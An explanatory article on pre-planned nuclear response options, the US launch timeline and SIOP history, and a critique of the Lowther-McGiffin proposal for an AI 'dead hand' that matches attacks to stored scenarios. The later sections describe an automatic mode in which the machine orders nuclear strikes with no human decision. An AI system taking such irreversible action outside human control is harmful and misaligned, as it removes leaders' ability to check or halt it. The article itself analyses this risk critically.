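# Predetermined response options in automated strategic systems and the risk of unintended escalation

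## What a predetermined response is and why time pressure produces it

A predetermined response option is a military reply that planners write, and leaders approve, before the event that would call for it. The best-known examples are nuclear strike plans, though armed forces prepare conventional replies in the same way. Such plans let a government act quickly under attack. But a reply chosen in advance may not suit the actual event, and a machine that selects or orders it could unintentionally start or widen a war.

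The Japan Times (2017) described a hypothetical case in which a military officer carrying an aluminium suitcase wakes the American president in the middle of the night to report that early-warning systems show 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles on their way from Russia. The missiles will land within 30 minutes. Bruce Blair, a Princeton disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer, estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire back.

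Nobody can draft a war plan in ten minutes, so the president would choose from plans that already exist. The suitcase reportedly holds a book of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president could pick one or, if time allowed, ask US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. The full set of prepared plans is called the response menu, and it changes with policy. In August 2026, the Pentagon was planning revisions that would give more weight to limited nuclear strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

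A trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone offers an option or carries it out. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes one in which early-warning teams must state their confidence that missiles threaten North America, and "medium" or "high" confidence sends the matter to the president. That trigger only presents options to a person, but a different design could use the same condition to start the launch itself.

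Nuclear response options are prepared in advance partly because time is short and partly because of how much detail the president must authorise. In most military operations, a president sets the objectives and leaves the method to commanders. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, explains that nuclear weapons are an exception. The president must authorise a specific course of action in unusual operational detail, and somebody has to work that detail out beforehand.

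### Deterrence and the command system

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the expected harm to them outweigh any gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying the weapons or by decapitation, which means killing the country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces so that no order reaches the surviving weapons.

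The order would travel through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must satisfy what *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Speed helps meet the first demand, but meeting the second usually requires another check, which takes time.

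One such check is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. A fault that causes an error in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause the same error in the other.

### The attack timeline

Blair's account follows a Russian missile attack from launch to impact. It is an expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule.

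| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends a course |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
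| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president names an option and proves their identity with codes; the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The schedule has almost no slack, since the last silo missile leaves as the first warhead arrives. The briefing starts on satellite data alone, and radar confirmation may not arrive until most of the president's seven minutes have passed. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. Because the targeting was finished long before, the order only has to identify a plan, give a launch time and supply the codes.

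Estimates of the president's share of the half-hour vary. Blair's schedule gives seven minutes, the Congressional Research Service reports that "some analysts" put it below ten, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, allows two or three at best. Part of the variation comes from different assumptions about the other steps. NTI elsewhere gives two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) says planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence.

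These estimates all come from outside the government. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration gave no figure in minutes but held that American procedures give the president "sufficient time", and that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the analysts are timing a massive surprise attack, which Chambers and colleagues also considered the least likely case. But a command system has to work in that case too, and its procedures reflect that requirement.

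The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at around 30 minutes for long-range missiles launched from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles fired from submarines nearer the American coast. Blair's schedule is too slow for the shorter flight. The last silo launch comes ten minutes after the president's choice, so a silo due to be hit at minute 15 would need an order by about minute 5, before the president had heard the options.

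No comparable public figure exists for hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Hays says they would give "only minutes" of warning, and groups them with regional and submarine-launched missiles. Much of the difficulty is detection rather than speed. Chambers and colleagues warned that existing sensors may not detect fast manoeuvring vehicles or advanced cruise missiles early enough. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

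### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before the warheads land. Some authors call this launch on warning. Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response that follows the first nuclear explosions, so the same phrase can describe launches based on very different amounts of evidence.

The United States adopted the posture in 1979, according to Falcone and colleagues, because officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy its Minuteman missiles and command posts. Missiles in silos create time pressure because the United States cannot move them to safety, even when it sees an attack coming. A president may lose the missiles by waiting, but cannot call them back after launching them. Bombers are easier to protect because they can take off on warning and return if the warning proves false.

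Missile submarines relieve the time pressure because an opponent cannot reliably find them. Chambers and colleagues judged that, with current technology, those on patrol are highly survivable. In Blair's timeline, they start firing several minutes after the Russian warheads begin to explode, and the delay does not reduce their ability to retaliate. A state with enough warheads at sea can therefore absorb an attack, establish what happened and still retaliate.

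Analysts disagree about how much pressure the silos create to launch quickly. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. Chambers and colleagues argued that the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. They still advised keeping the option to launch under attack, because an attacker who cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to strike. By contrast, retired Admiral James Winnefeld, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), argued that the rush could lead a president to miss a real attack or answer a false one, and that the president should be able to order a delayed response. The Department of Defense took a position between these two in 2022, saying that the United States keeps the ability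 to launch under attack but does not rely on it.

Submarines protect the weapons but not the person who gives the order. A president who expected to die within minutes, or who thought the communication links were about to fail, could feel pressed to act at once even with every submarine safe at sea. Chambers and colleagues recognised this danger and recommended strengthening the command system as well as the forces. Fear of decapitation also makes retaliation without a living leader look attractive to some planners.

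### Four degrees of automation

Machines already do part of this work, and they could do more. With the least automation, satellites and computers detect a launch and predict where the missiles will land, and people do the rest. American practice, as Blair describes it, is close to this, because a general or admiral recommends the response. A machine could also match the event to the response menu and recommend an option for a human to accept or refuse, an arrangement called manual mode.

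Further along the scale of automation, a machine selects an option and carries it out when a set period ends, unless somebody intervenes. At the far end, in automatic mode, the machine selects an option and orders it without any further human decision. Discussions of this end of the scale usually refer to the Soviet Union's Perimeter system.

The largest step is from recommending to acting unless stopped, because the machine then goes ahead if no one replies. Blair noted that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time for the emergency conference, in real events as well as in exercises. If a president were equally hard to reach, a machine that acts unless stopped would fire, whereas one that only recommends would do nothing.

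Manual mode has its own weakness. Operators may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Falcone and colleagues pointed out that real attacks are so rare that a warning system will be right almost every time if it always indicates "no attack". Operators learn to trust the system from these easy cases, which don't show whether it would be right when an attack might be under way.

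Stated American policy rules out the two higher degrees for nuclear weapons. The 2022 review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress later added a policy statement that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

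Planning in advance and automating are separate choices. A government can write strike plans and leave every decision to people, or it can automate its warning sensors without planning any response. The danger depends on how the two are combined. Suppose a government has planned a limited strike in response to a nuclear attack on an ally. A president with a day to think can notice that the real attack differs from the one the planners imagined and have the plan changed. A president with seven minutes can accept or reject the plan but can hardly change it. If the plan is tied to an automatic trigger, nobody checks whether it fits the actual attack.

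### Routes to unintended escalation

Unintended escalation is a rise in violence that no leader chose. It can come from a malfunction. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the American warning system to display a Soviet attack, and a launch in reply would have started a war. It can also come from an unauthorised act, such as an officer firing a weapon without the president's order, or from the unforeseen effects of a deliberate move. For example, a president might order a small nuclear strike to stop the fighting, but the strike might kill far more civilians than expected and provoke a larger one in return.

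The Department of Defense's 2022 review applied the term "unintended nuclear escalation" to accidental and unauthorised use, and American safeguards concentrate on those. Codes and two-person procedures can stop a rogue officer, but not a properly authorised order based on a misreading of the enemy. Chambers and colleagues thought such orders were the greater risk, above all in the middle of a war, when leaders have little time to work out what an opponent's strike was meant to achieve. They rated a massive launch on a false alarm as extremely unlikely, partly because every past false warning had been identified before it reached the point of a presidential decision. Human analysts helped catch those errors, so the record is weaker evidence about a system without them.

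## How nuclear response menus are written and carried out

The menu a president would choose from in those few minutes takes more than a year to write. The American process is the best documented, because researchers have obtained many declassified Cold War plans and the GAO, Congress's audit agency, has twice described the process to Congress.

### From presidential guidance to a list of targets

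The United States writes its nuclear war plan in four steps, according to GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991). The president first issues a directive, usually broad, on the purposes of nuclear weapons and the kinds of target they should threaten. The secretary of defense expands it into a policy paper of fewer than 20 pages, which covers planning assumptions, attack options and limits on targeting. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then issues an annex of about 250 pages, which sets how many options the planners must write, what each should accomplish and in what circumstances a president could use it. Finally, a military planning staff in Nebraska writes the plan. In 1991, a plan took about 18 months to develop.

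The president chooses from options whose number and purpose military staff decided long in advance. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) reports that, according to officials, the guidance process had remained virtually unchanged since 1991, although Strategic Command now writes the plan. GAO relied on briefings and summaries because the Department of Defense would not show it the main guidance documents or the war plan.

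Guidance can also fall out of date. In mid-2012, the presidential directive was ten years old and the chairman's guidance was eight. The chairman's staff should have revised the chairman's guidance after the secretary of defense issued new guidance in 2008, but they waited for a policy review and then for a new presidential directive.

Planners search an intelligence database for installations that fit the guidance. GAO lists four categories of target: nuclear forces, military and political leadership, other military forces, and industry that supports a war. For the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, known as SIOP-62 because it covered fiscal year 1962, planners narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, that one weapon could often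 destroy several neighbouring installations, so 1,060 aimpoints covered all 3,729.

### Assigning weapons and timing their arrival

Some weapons will fail or miss, so planners often assign several to one aimpoint. They use a figure called damage expectancy, which combines the chances that a weapon arrives, detonates and does the required damage. If each weapon independently has a probability *p* of destroying the target, the probability that *n* weapons will destroy it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 60 percent, two weapons give a probability of 84 percent and three give about 94 percent.

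Under this formula, raising the required probability from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of weapons needed, while lowering it to 70 percent cuts the number almost in half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave the same ratios to the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published the record of that meeting.

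SIOP-62 set very high standards for target damage. When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they answered three, each of 80 kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons.

Planners must also prevent the weapons from destroying one another, since a nuclear explosion can bring down a friendly bomber or disable a warhead arriving nearby. They give each weapon an arrival time and each aircraft a route, then check the whole set for conflicts, a step the military calls deconfliction. In SIOP-62, missiles would arrive first, then aircraft from bases near the Soviet bloc, and finally bombers from the United States. The earliest weapons would hit the outer air defences and open corridors for the aircraft behind them.

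Planners fix the targets, weapons, routes and times, then package them into attack options. Each option is a complete operation whose parts depend on one another. If a president removed the strikes on one country's air defences, bombers due to cross that country an hour later might not get through.

### SIOP-62 and the problem of China

SIOP-62 took effect in April 1961. Under the plan, US forces on alert would have delivered 1,706 weapons to 725 aimpoints in the Soviet Union, China and allied states. Given time to prepare every bomber and missile, the United States would have delivered 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aimpoints.

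In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the Archive's blog, Unredacted, describes the declassified report that gives these figures. The journalist and historian Fred Kaplan, using Navy papers, had earlier reported an estimate of 285 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China together. Even the higher estimate may be too low, because the planners calculated damage mainly from blast and gave little weight to fire.

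The plan would have killed millions of Chinese even if China had stayed out of the war. According to Kaplan, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked at a briefing whether the plan had an option to leave China out if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, replied that he hoped nobody would think of that "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup objected that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good one.

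SIOP-62 had 14 options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. Option 1 would launch 1,004 bombers and missiles at once, while Option 14 would launch 2,244 after at least 14 hours of warning. None was a plan for a war against the Soviet Union alone.

A president could hold some strikes back. The plan allowed him to spare the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, except for their air defences, and the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that he could also order commanders to leave out a category of target, such as cities. But they warned that partial execution carried "grave risks", and that they had "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once the order had gone out. Shoup knew about these provisions and thought them too weak to rely on.

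President Eisenhower had approved the plan's creation, but he told an aide that its superfluous targeting and overkill frightened the devil out of him. The historian David Rosenberg later called it a technical triumph, but also "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the inflexible German war plan of 1914.

### The Schlesinger reforms

The Kennedy administration divided the US nuclear war plan, the SIOP, into five options, some of which avoided directly attacking cities. The pre-emptive options were for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) gives the approximate sizes of the options as of 1971, based on declassified files.

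| Type of strike | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and high-level command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities, and high-level command centres | 3,200 | 2,100 |
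| Retaliatory | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and urban industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

By then a president could exclude China, Poland or Romania from the attack, so the planners had dealt with Shoup's complaint. He could also spare the command centres in Moscow or Beijing so that there would be someone left to negotiate with. But he still had no small option. Even after a later revision reduced it, the smallest strike used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a government study completed in 1973. The report also notes that the planning system could already produce limited attacks, but that planners had no national policy on what such attacks should achieve.

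Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, pressed for smaller nuclear options from 1969 onward. He feared that the United States would be paralysed in a crisis if its only plan was an all-out attack, and he doubted that an opponent would believe a threat to carry one out. In January 1974 Nixon ordered a wide range of limited options. In April his secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, issued the detailed guidance, and the policy became known as the Schlesinger Doctrine. Schlesinger had told Congress that the country needed choices "other than suicide or surrender", according to *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

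The guidance called for four kinds of option. Major attack options were the existing plan's large strikes against nuclear forces, leaders and the industry an enemy would need to recover after the war. Selected attack options covered narrower groups of targets, and regional options dealt with a war in one part of the world. Limited options used the fewest weapons and were meant to show an opponent how serious the situation had become and signal a "desire to exercise restraint", in the hope that both sides would then stop.

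General John Meyer, who commanded the American bomber and missile forces, doubted that Soviet leaders would regard any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis. However, in a 1974 memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?*, Kissinger argued that too mild a strike could persuade the enemy to persevere or reply in kind. A limited option therefore had to be small enough to look restrained and large enough to make the enemy stop, and planners had no way to test whether any size of attack would do both.

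The reforms were also slow. Nixon had his first briefing on the war plan in January 1969, a week after taking office, but the first plan written under the new guidance did not take effect until early 1976. Schlesinger's guidance described the major and selected options in detail but the limited ones only in general terms. Burr thinks this may be because plausible examples were hard to devise.

### The current plan and adaptive planning

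The Pentagon retired the SIOP name in 2003, and the contents of later plans are secret. Officials told GAO in 2012 that presidential guidance identified the adversaries and scenarios planners must prepare options for, and required a structure that avoids an "all-or-nothing" response. GAO did not publish the number of options or the size of the smallest one.

The secretary of defense's guidance also explained why the military must be able to develop new options quickly. This adaptive planning means changing a prepared option or writing a new one after a crisis has begun. Hays notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists it among the five essential functions of NC3.

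Adaptive planning could help in a crisis that lasted for days, but probably not in a surprise attack. Planners would still have to choose targets, assign weapons and check the timing, and GAO's account does not include how long this takes.

### The briefing book

The suitcase that holds the president's book of options is usually called the nuclear football. President Eisenhower's aides carried an early version by 1957, which held emergency proclamations and papers authorising the use of nuclear weapons but no set of attack options. Burr (2025) traces the change to Kennedy, who asked in January 1962 what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike and how the officers there would know the caller was really the president. According to the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), Kennedy did not want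 to be limited to saying yes or no to a request from the Joint Chiefs.

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs produced the SIOP Execution Handbook, later known as the black book, which condensed the war plan for the president. Accompanying booklets explained the options and their estimated casualties with "cartoons and color schemes". The writer William Manchester reported that the pages looked like comic books and were designed so that an aide could quickly tell Kennedy how many people would die under "Retaliation Able", "Retaliation Baker" or "Retaliation Charlie".

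### The order and the launch crews

The codes that prove the president's identity are on a laminated card known as the biscuit. The card is a weak point because the president can be separated from it. President Carter once left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff separated him from his card, which later turned up in a shoe. The aide with the football had been left behind at the hotel where the shooting took place.

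The war room sends the missile, submarine and bomber crews a short coded order called an Emergency Action Message. It specifies an option already stored in the crews' documents and computers.

Each crew checks that the message is genuine by comparing the codes in it with codes the crew keeps locked away. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must agree that the codes match before they turn their launch keys together, and a second crew in another centre normally has to do the same. These checks confirm that the order came through the proper channel, but not that it was a suitable response.

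### The weaknesses of a menu

Bruce Blair, whose timeline of a missile attack appears in the previous section, thought the whole sequence left people with too little to decide. In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis quotes him describing it as "going to war by checklist, enacting a prepared script". Blair called much of the decision process "quasi-automatic", even though people carry out every step. Lewis was unsure "hair trigger" was a helpful name for this condition but agreed that leaders and officers might perform badly under such stress.

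The history of the war plan supports part of Blair's criticism. Leaders can choose only among the options planners have shown them, and planners have not always shown them everything. After Kissinger visited the planning headquarters in 1970 to learn about the SIOP, its commander reported that his staff had deliberately avoided discussing certain aspects of the plan. The limited options Kissinger wanted did not exist until a president ordered them, and a president who had never studied the plan would not have known they were missing.

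Options are also hard to change quickly. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged this to Kennedy when describing an earlier plan, and the problem persisted in later ones. In 1991 Pentagon officials told GAO that they saved significant changes for the following year's plan because inserting them into the current one could make it "unworkable".

A summary page that gives one casualty figure for each option is easy to read, but it leaves out how the planners reached the figure, including their neglect of fire. It also cannot show how the enemy would respond, which would largely determine the final number of deaths. Burr (2023) found that government casualty estimates from the 1980s onward remain unavailable, and that it is not clear whether the government still makes them. William Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, dismissed the idea that the football was an "ever ready Answer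 Box" and wrote that it raised as many questions as it answered.

All of these weaknesses are present when a person makes the choice, and a machine that selected from the same menu would inherit them.

### The planners' reply

Military planners have long argued for keeping response options few and simple. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that an all-out attack would wreck communications and command posts, so the response had to be simple enough to carry out in the confusion. They believed too many options would add to that confusion and make success less likely.

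A staff that improvised a nuclear strike would need time to find targets and match weapons to them, so the strike would be slower than a preplanned one. It would probably also be less discriminate, because the secretary of defense's guidance sets limits on collateral damage that can rule out even an important target, and applying them takes careful work. An improvised strike would also be harder to control. Without agreed times and routes, American weapons could interfere with one another or with those of NATO allies, and commanders might not know which forces remained.

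These points justify preparing options in advance, but not the particular options in SIOP-62. Kissinger accepted the need for advance planning but concluded, contrary to the Joint Chiefs, that a president needed more prepared options because nobody could devise a small strike in the middle of a crisis. The planners' argument also assumes that the prepared option roughly suits the event, because otherwise good coordination only makes the wrong attack more efficient.

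Leaders can reduce that danger by working on the plans beforehand. A Carter administration memorandum, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, advised that the plans would match leaders' preferences only if they dealt with the planners repeatedly. Carter studied the plans closely, but Gulley recalled that most presidents took little interest in the football and seldom asked how its contents had changed.

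## The proposal to let a machine select the response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, have proposed that every president work through possible attacks in peacetime, choose a response to each and store the choices in a machine. When an attack came, the machine would find the stored scenario that best matched it and either recommend the chosen response or order it. The United States has not adopted the proposal, but it is detailed enough to show where such a system could fail.

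### The 2019 argument

They first made the case in August 2019 in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article that the US Air Force's Air University republished. A dead hand is a system that can retaliate after an attack has killed a country's leaders. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

The authors begin their argument with what they call "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. The authors expected newer weapons to cut it further, and quoted Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so a strike that fast would require a launcher fairly close to the target.

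They were equally worried about low-flying cruise missiles that radar might miss, because an opponent could use them to disable the command system before the main attack.

They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions". The president would decide in advance how to respond to a given act. The machine would detect the attack, determine which approved option was appropriate and direct the forces. The proposers stressed that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons.

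The 2019 article also lists three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, and decide on a reply afterwards. Many Americans would already have died, perhaps including the country's leaders.
- It could invest in intelligence about an opponent's preparations and strike first when an attack looked imminent. The authors called this "antithetical to American values" but thought it might be preferable to the destruction of American society.
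- It could place missiles near its opponents' borders so that they had as little time as Americans did, in the hope of pushing everyone towards arms control. The authors believed that similar pressure had produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but a single nuclear power could ruin the plan by refusing to negotiate.

The authors did not insist on the AI option. They said their main concern was that neither the current modernisation plan nor its opponents adequately addressed shrinking decision time. They expected AI to relieve the problem only "to a small degree", partly because a machine cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program can learn the board game Go.

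### The 2024 design

The 2019 article left most of the mechanism unspecified. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) supplies much of the missing detail.

The process begins in peacetime, after an election. The new president and advisers go through a range of possible first strikes on the United States, and the president picks a preferred response to each. Staff enter these choices into the system.

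When sensors later detect a possible attack, several algorithms of different design answer the same question, such as whether an infrared signature comes from an intercontinental missile. The system passes the result on only if they all agree. If they disagree, a human has to step in.

The system then looks for the stored scenario closest to the attack. In manual mode, it shows the president the matching response during the emergency conference, and the president decides. In automatic mode, it authorises the response itself. A president could keep the system in manual mode most of the time, switch it to automatic in a crisis and tell the opponent that any strike would now trigger an automatic response.

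Lowther and McGiffin modelled their design on the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous vessels. In that model, AI helps to interpret sensor data, but the top-level decisions come from scenarios and outcomes that people planned beforehand. Lowther and McGiffin therefore maintain that their design gives AI no decision-making authority. That description is fair when an attack closely resembles a scenario the president has studied, but otherwise the machine has to extend the president's choice to a case the president never considered.

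The rule about disagreement also creates a problem in automatic mode. If the algorithms disagree and the system waits for a human, that person may already be dead, and the system would then fail in the situation it was built for. If it proceeds without a human, the rule no longer acts as a safeguard. Lowther and McGiffin do not say which should happen.

### What the design would gain

The most obvious gain is time. In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, the president names an option between minutes 17 and 20. A machine could choose almost instantly, but Lowther and McGiffin endorse the existing practice of confirming an attack by both satellite and radar. Radar confirmation comes between minutes 10 and 15, so a machine that waited for it would save roughly five to seven minutes. To save much more, it would have to act on satellite data alone.

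Choosing a response faster also does not help against a missile that the sensors never detect. The stealthy cruise missiles prominent in the 2019 argument are a reason to build better sensors or a command system that can survive a first strike.

Lowther and McGiffin make a stronger point about preparation. American commanders rehearse nuclear war regularly, but the president, who alone can order it, does not take part. A president under attack would have to choose a response without that practice, possibly while being rushed to a bunker or an aircraft. Lowther and McGiffin call this "on-the-job training at its worst". Their claim that the president would never have practised is too sweeping, since Carter took part in a nuclear drill, according to a National Security Archive publication cited by the physicist Frank von Hippel. But it is hard to defend leaving a president's first serious look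 at the options until an attack.

A president could get this benefit without a machine that selects the response, by studying scenarios, joining exercises and recording preferences on paper. Manual mode would add a quick reminder of what the president had chosen when calm.

Automatic mode is meant to convince an opponent that killing the president, or striking before anyone could respond, would not prevent retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin think this would encourage restraint and give a crisis a chance to ease. It would do so only if the opponent believed the announcement and trusted the system not to fire by mistake.

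### An attack that fits no scenario

Much depends on what "closest" means. Suppose a president has stored replies to four kinds of attack. The numbers below are invented.

| Stored scenario | Missiles detected | Share heading for cities | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning shot | 2 | 0% | Conventional strike on the launch site |
| 2. Strike on military bases | 20 | 0% | 20 nuclear warheads on military bases |
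| 3. Strike on missile silos | 300 | 10% | Large nuclear attack on nuclear forces and command posts |
| 4. Strike on cities | 100 | 80% | Large nuclear attack on industry in and around cities |

Sensors now report 80 missiles, of which 24, or 30 percent, appear to be heading for cities. The attack is four times the size of scenario 2, but far less of it is aimed at cities than in scenario 4.

A simple way to measure closeness is to add the difference in the number of missiles to the difference in city share in percentage points. The scenario with the lowest total is the closest. Scenario 2 scores 60 + 30 = 90 and scenario 4 scores 20 + 50 = 70, so the machine selects scenario 4 and attacks industry in cities.

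A different team of engineers might decide that an attack's targets are better evidence of its purpose than its size is, and count each percentage point three times. Scenario 2 would then score 60 + 90 = 150 and scenario 4 would score 20 + 150 = 170, so the machine would send 20 warheads to military bases. The attack and the president's choices are the same as before, and only the weighting, which a president might never have heard of, is different.

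Suppose the second team's system is in use and the sensors misjudge where three of the 80 missiles will land, so that 27 seem to be heading for cities instead of 24.

| Stored scenario | Score with equal weights | Score with city share tripled | City share tripled, with the sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 168 | 179 |
| 2 | 90 | **150** | 161 |
| 3 | 240 | 280 | 291 |
| 4 | **70** | 170 | **159** |

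The lowest score in each column is in bold. An error about three missiles shifts the target of the reply from military bases to cities, because the attack lies near the boundary between two scenarios, where the stored reply changes abruptly. Any small menu of replies has such boundaries.

Errors of this kind are likely with the weapons that worried Lowther and McGiffin most. In their 2019 article, they warn that hypersonic glide vehicles, which a missile carries aloft and releases to glide and manoeuvre towards the target, could hide that target until the last few seconds. Any estimate of the share of missiles heading for cities would then be largely a guess, even though the choice of response might depend entirely on it.

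The machine also ignores anything it does not measure, which in this example includes who fired the missiles, whether the warheads are nuclear and whether the opponent's leaders ordered the launch. Two attacks that differ in all of these ways would get the same reply if their sizes and apparent targets matched. Measuring more features helps, but the number of cases grows quickly. Five features with ten possible values each produce 100,000 combinations, far more than a president could study.

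A better design might set a maximum distance, so that an attack too unlike every scenario goes to a human. It might also show the president the second-best match and how close the scores were. Lowther and McGiffin mention neither. Their rule that algorithms must agree could help if it also covered the matching step. Two algorithms with the two weightings above would disagree, so a person would have to decide. Leaving the decision to a person would work in manual mode, but in automatic mode there might again be nobody to decide.

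A president would face the same ambiguous data but could see that neither reply fits and choose something smaller, or wait. A machine instructed only to find the closest match will select one of the two replies even when neither fits.

### Old choices, diplomacy and the end of a war

Even a good match may produce a response that no longer makes sense. Lowther and McGiffin set no schedule for revising the stored choices, so a president could make them shortly after an election and leave them untouched for years. GAO found that the presidential guidance was ten years old in 2012, which suggests the worry is realistic. In the meantime, the opponent might move its forces, gain an ally or replace its government. The president might also change their mind and forget to update the stored choices.

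If a president dies, authority passes at once to a successor, who may be alive and in contact with the forces but has stored no choices. A system in automatic mode could carry out the dead president's preference while the new president was still working out what had happened, and the 2024 design has no rule for this.

Stored choices also leave out any diplomacy under way at the time. Suppose the opponent's leader calls within minutes of the launch to say that a mutinous crew fired the missiles, and offers proof. A president could decide to wait, but a machine comparing sensor data with scenarios could not take the call into account unless its designers let someone put the response on hold. The rules for such a hold would need care. Making it easy to use would weaken the threat of an automatic reply and let an opponent buy time with a false call, but too many restrictions might leave the president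 unable to stop a response that had become pointless.

The design allows a switch from manual to automatic mode, so the president can presumably switch back. But communications may fail in an attack. The designers would have to decide whether the system should then keep its last setting, return to manual or treat the silence as evidence that the president is dead.

Ending the exchange is harder still. The 2019 article lists "nuclear war termination" among the reasons that leaders and forces need continuous communication, but neither article explains how an automated system would determine when to stop. The scenarios the president studies in the 2024 design are first strikes against an undamaged country. After one round of attacks, some American forces and sensors would be gone, and a few more incoming missiles could be the start of a second wave or the last weapons launched before a ceasefire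 order reached their crews. A machine in automatic mode would match these missiles to one of the original scenarios and fire again, unless someone had written a rule to prevent it.

Human planners face many of these problems with ordinary war plans too, but an outdated option in a briefing book has no effect until a president chooses it.

### When several algorithms make the same mistake

Lowther and McGiffin's main protection against error is to require several algorithms to agree. They compare this to the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each safeguard has holes like a slice of cheese. If the holes are in different places, an error that gets through one slice will be blocked by another.

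The comparison works only if the holes are in different places, meaning that the algorithms fail independently. Algorithms that read the same satellite feed will all receive the same false data if the satellite registers sunlight as a rocket plume or an opponent plants a false signal. The combined error rate can be tiny when faults are independent, but it cannot fall below the rate of a fault that affects every algorithm at once, however many algorithms read the feed.

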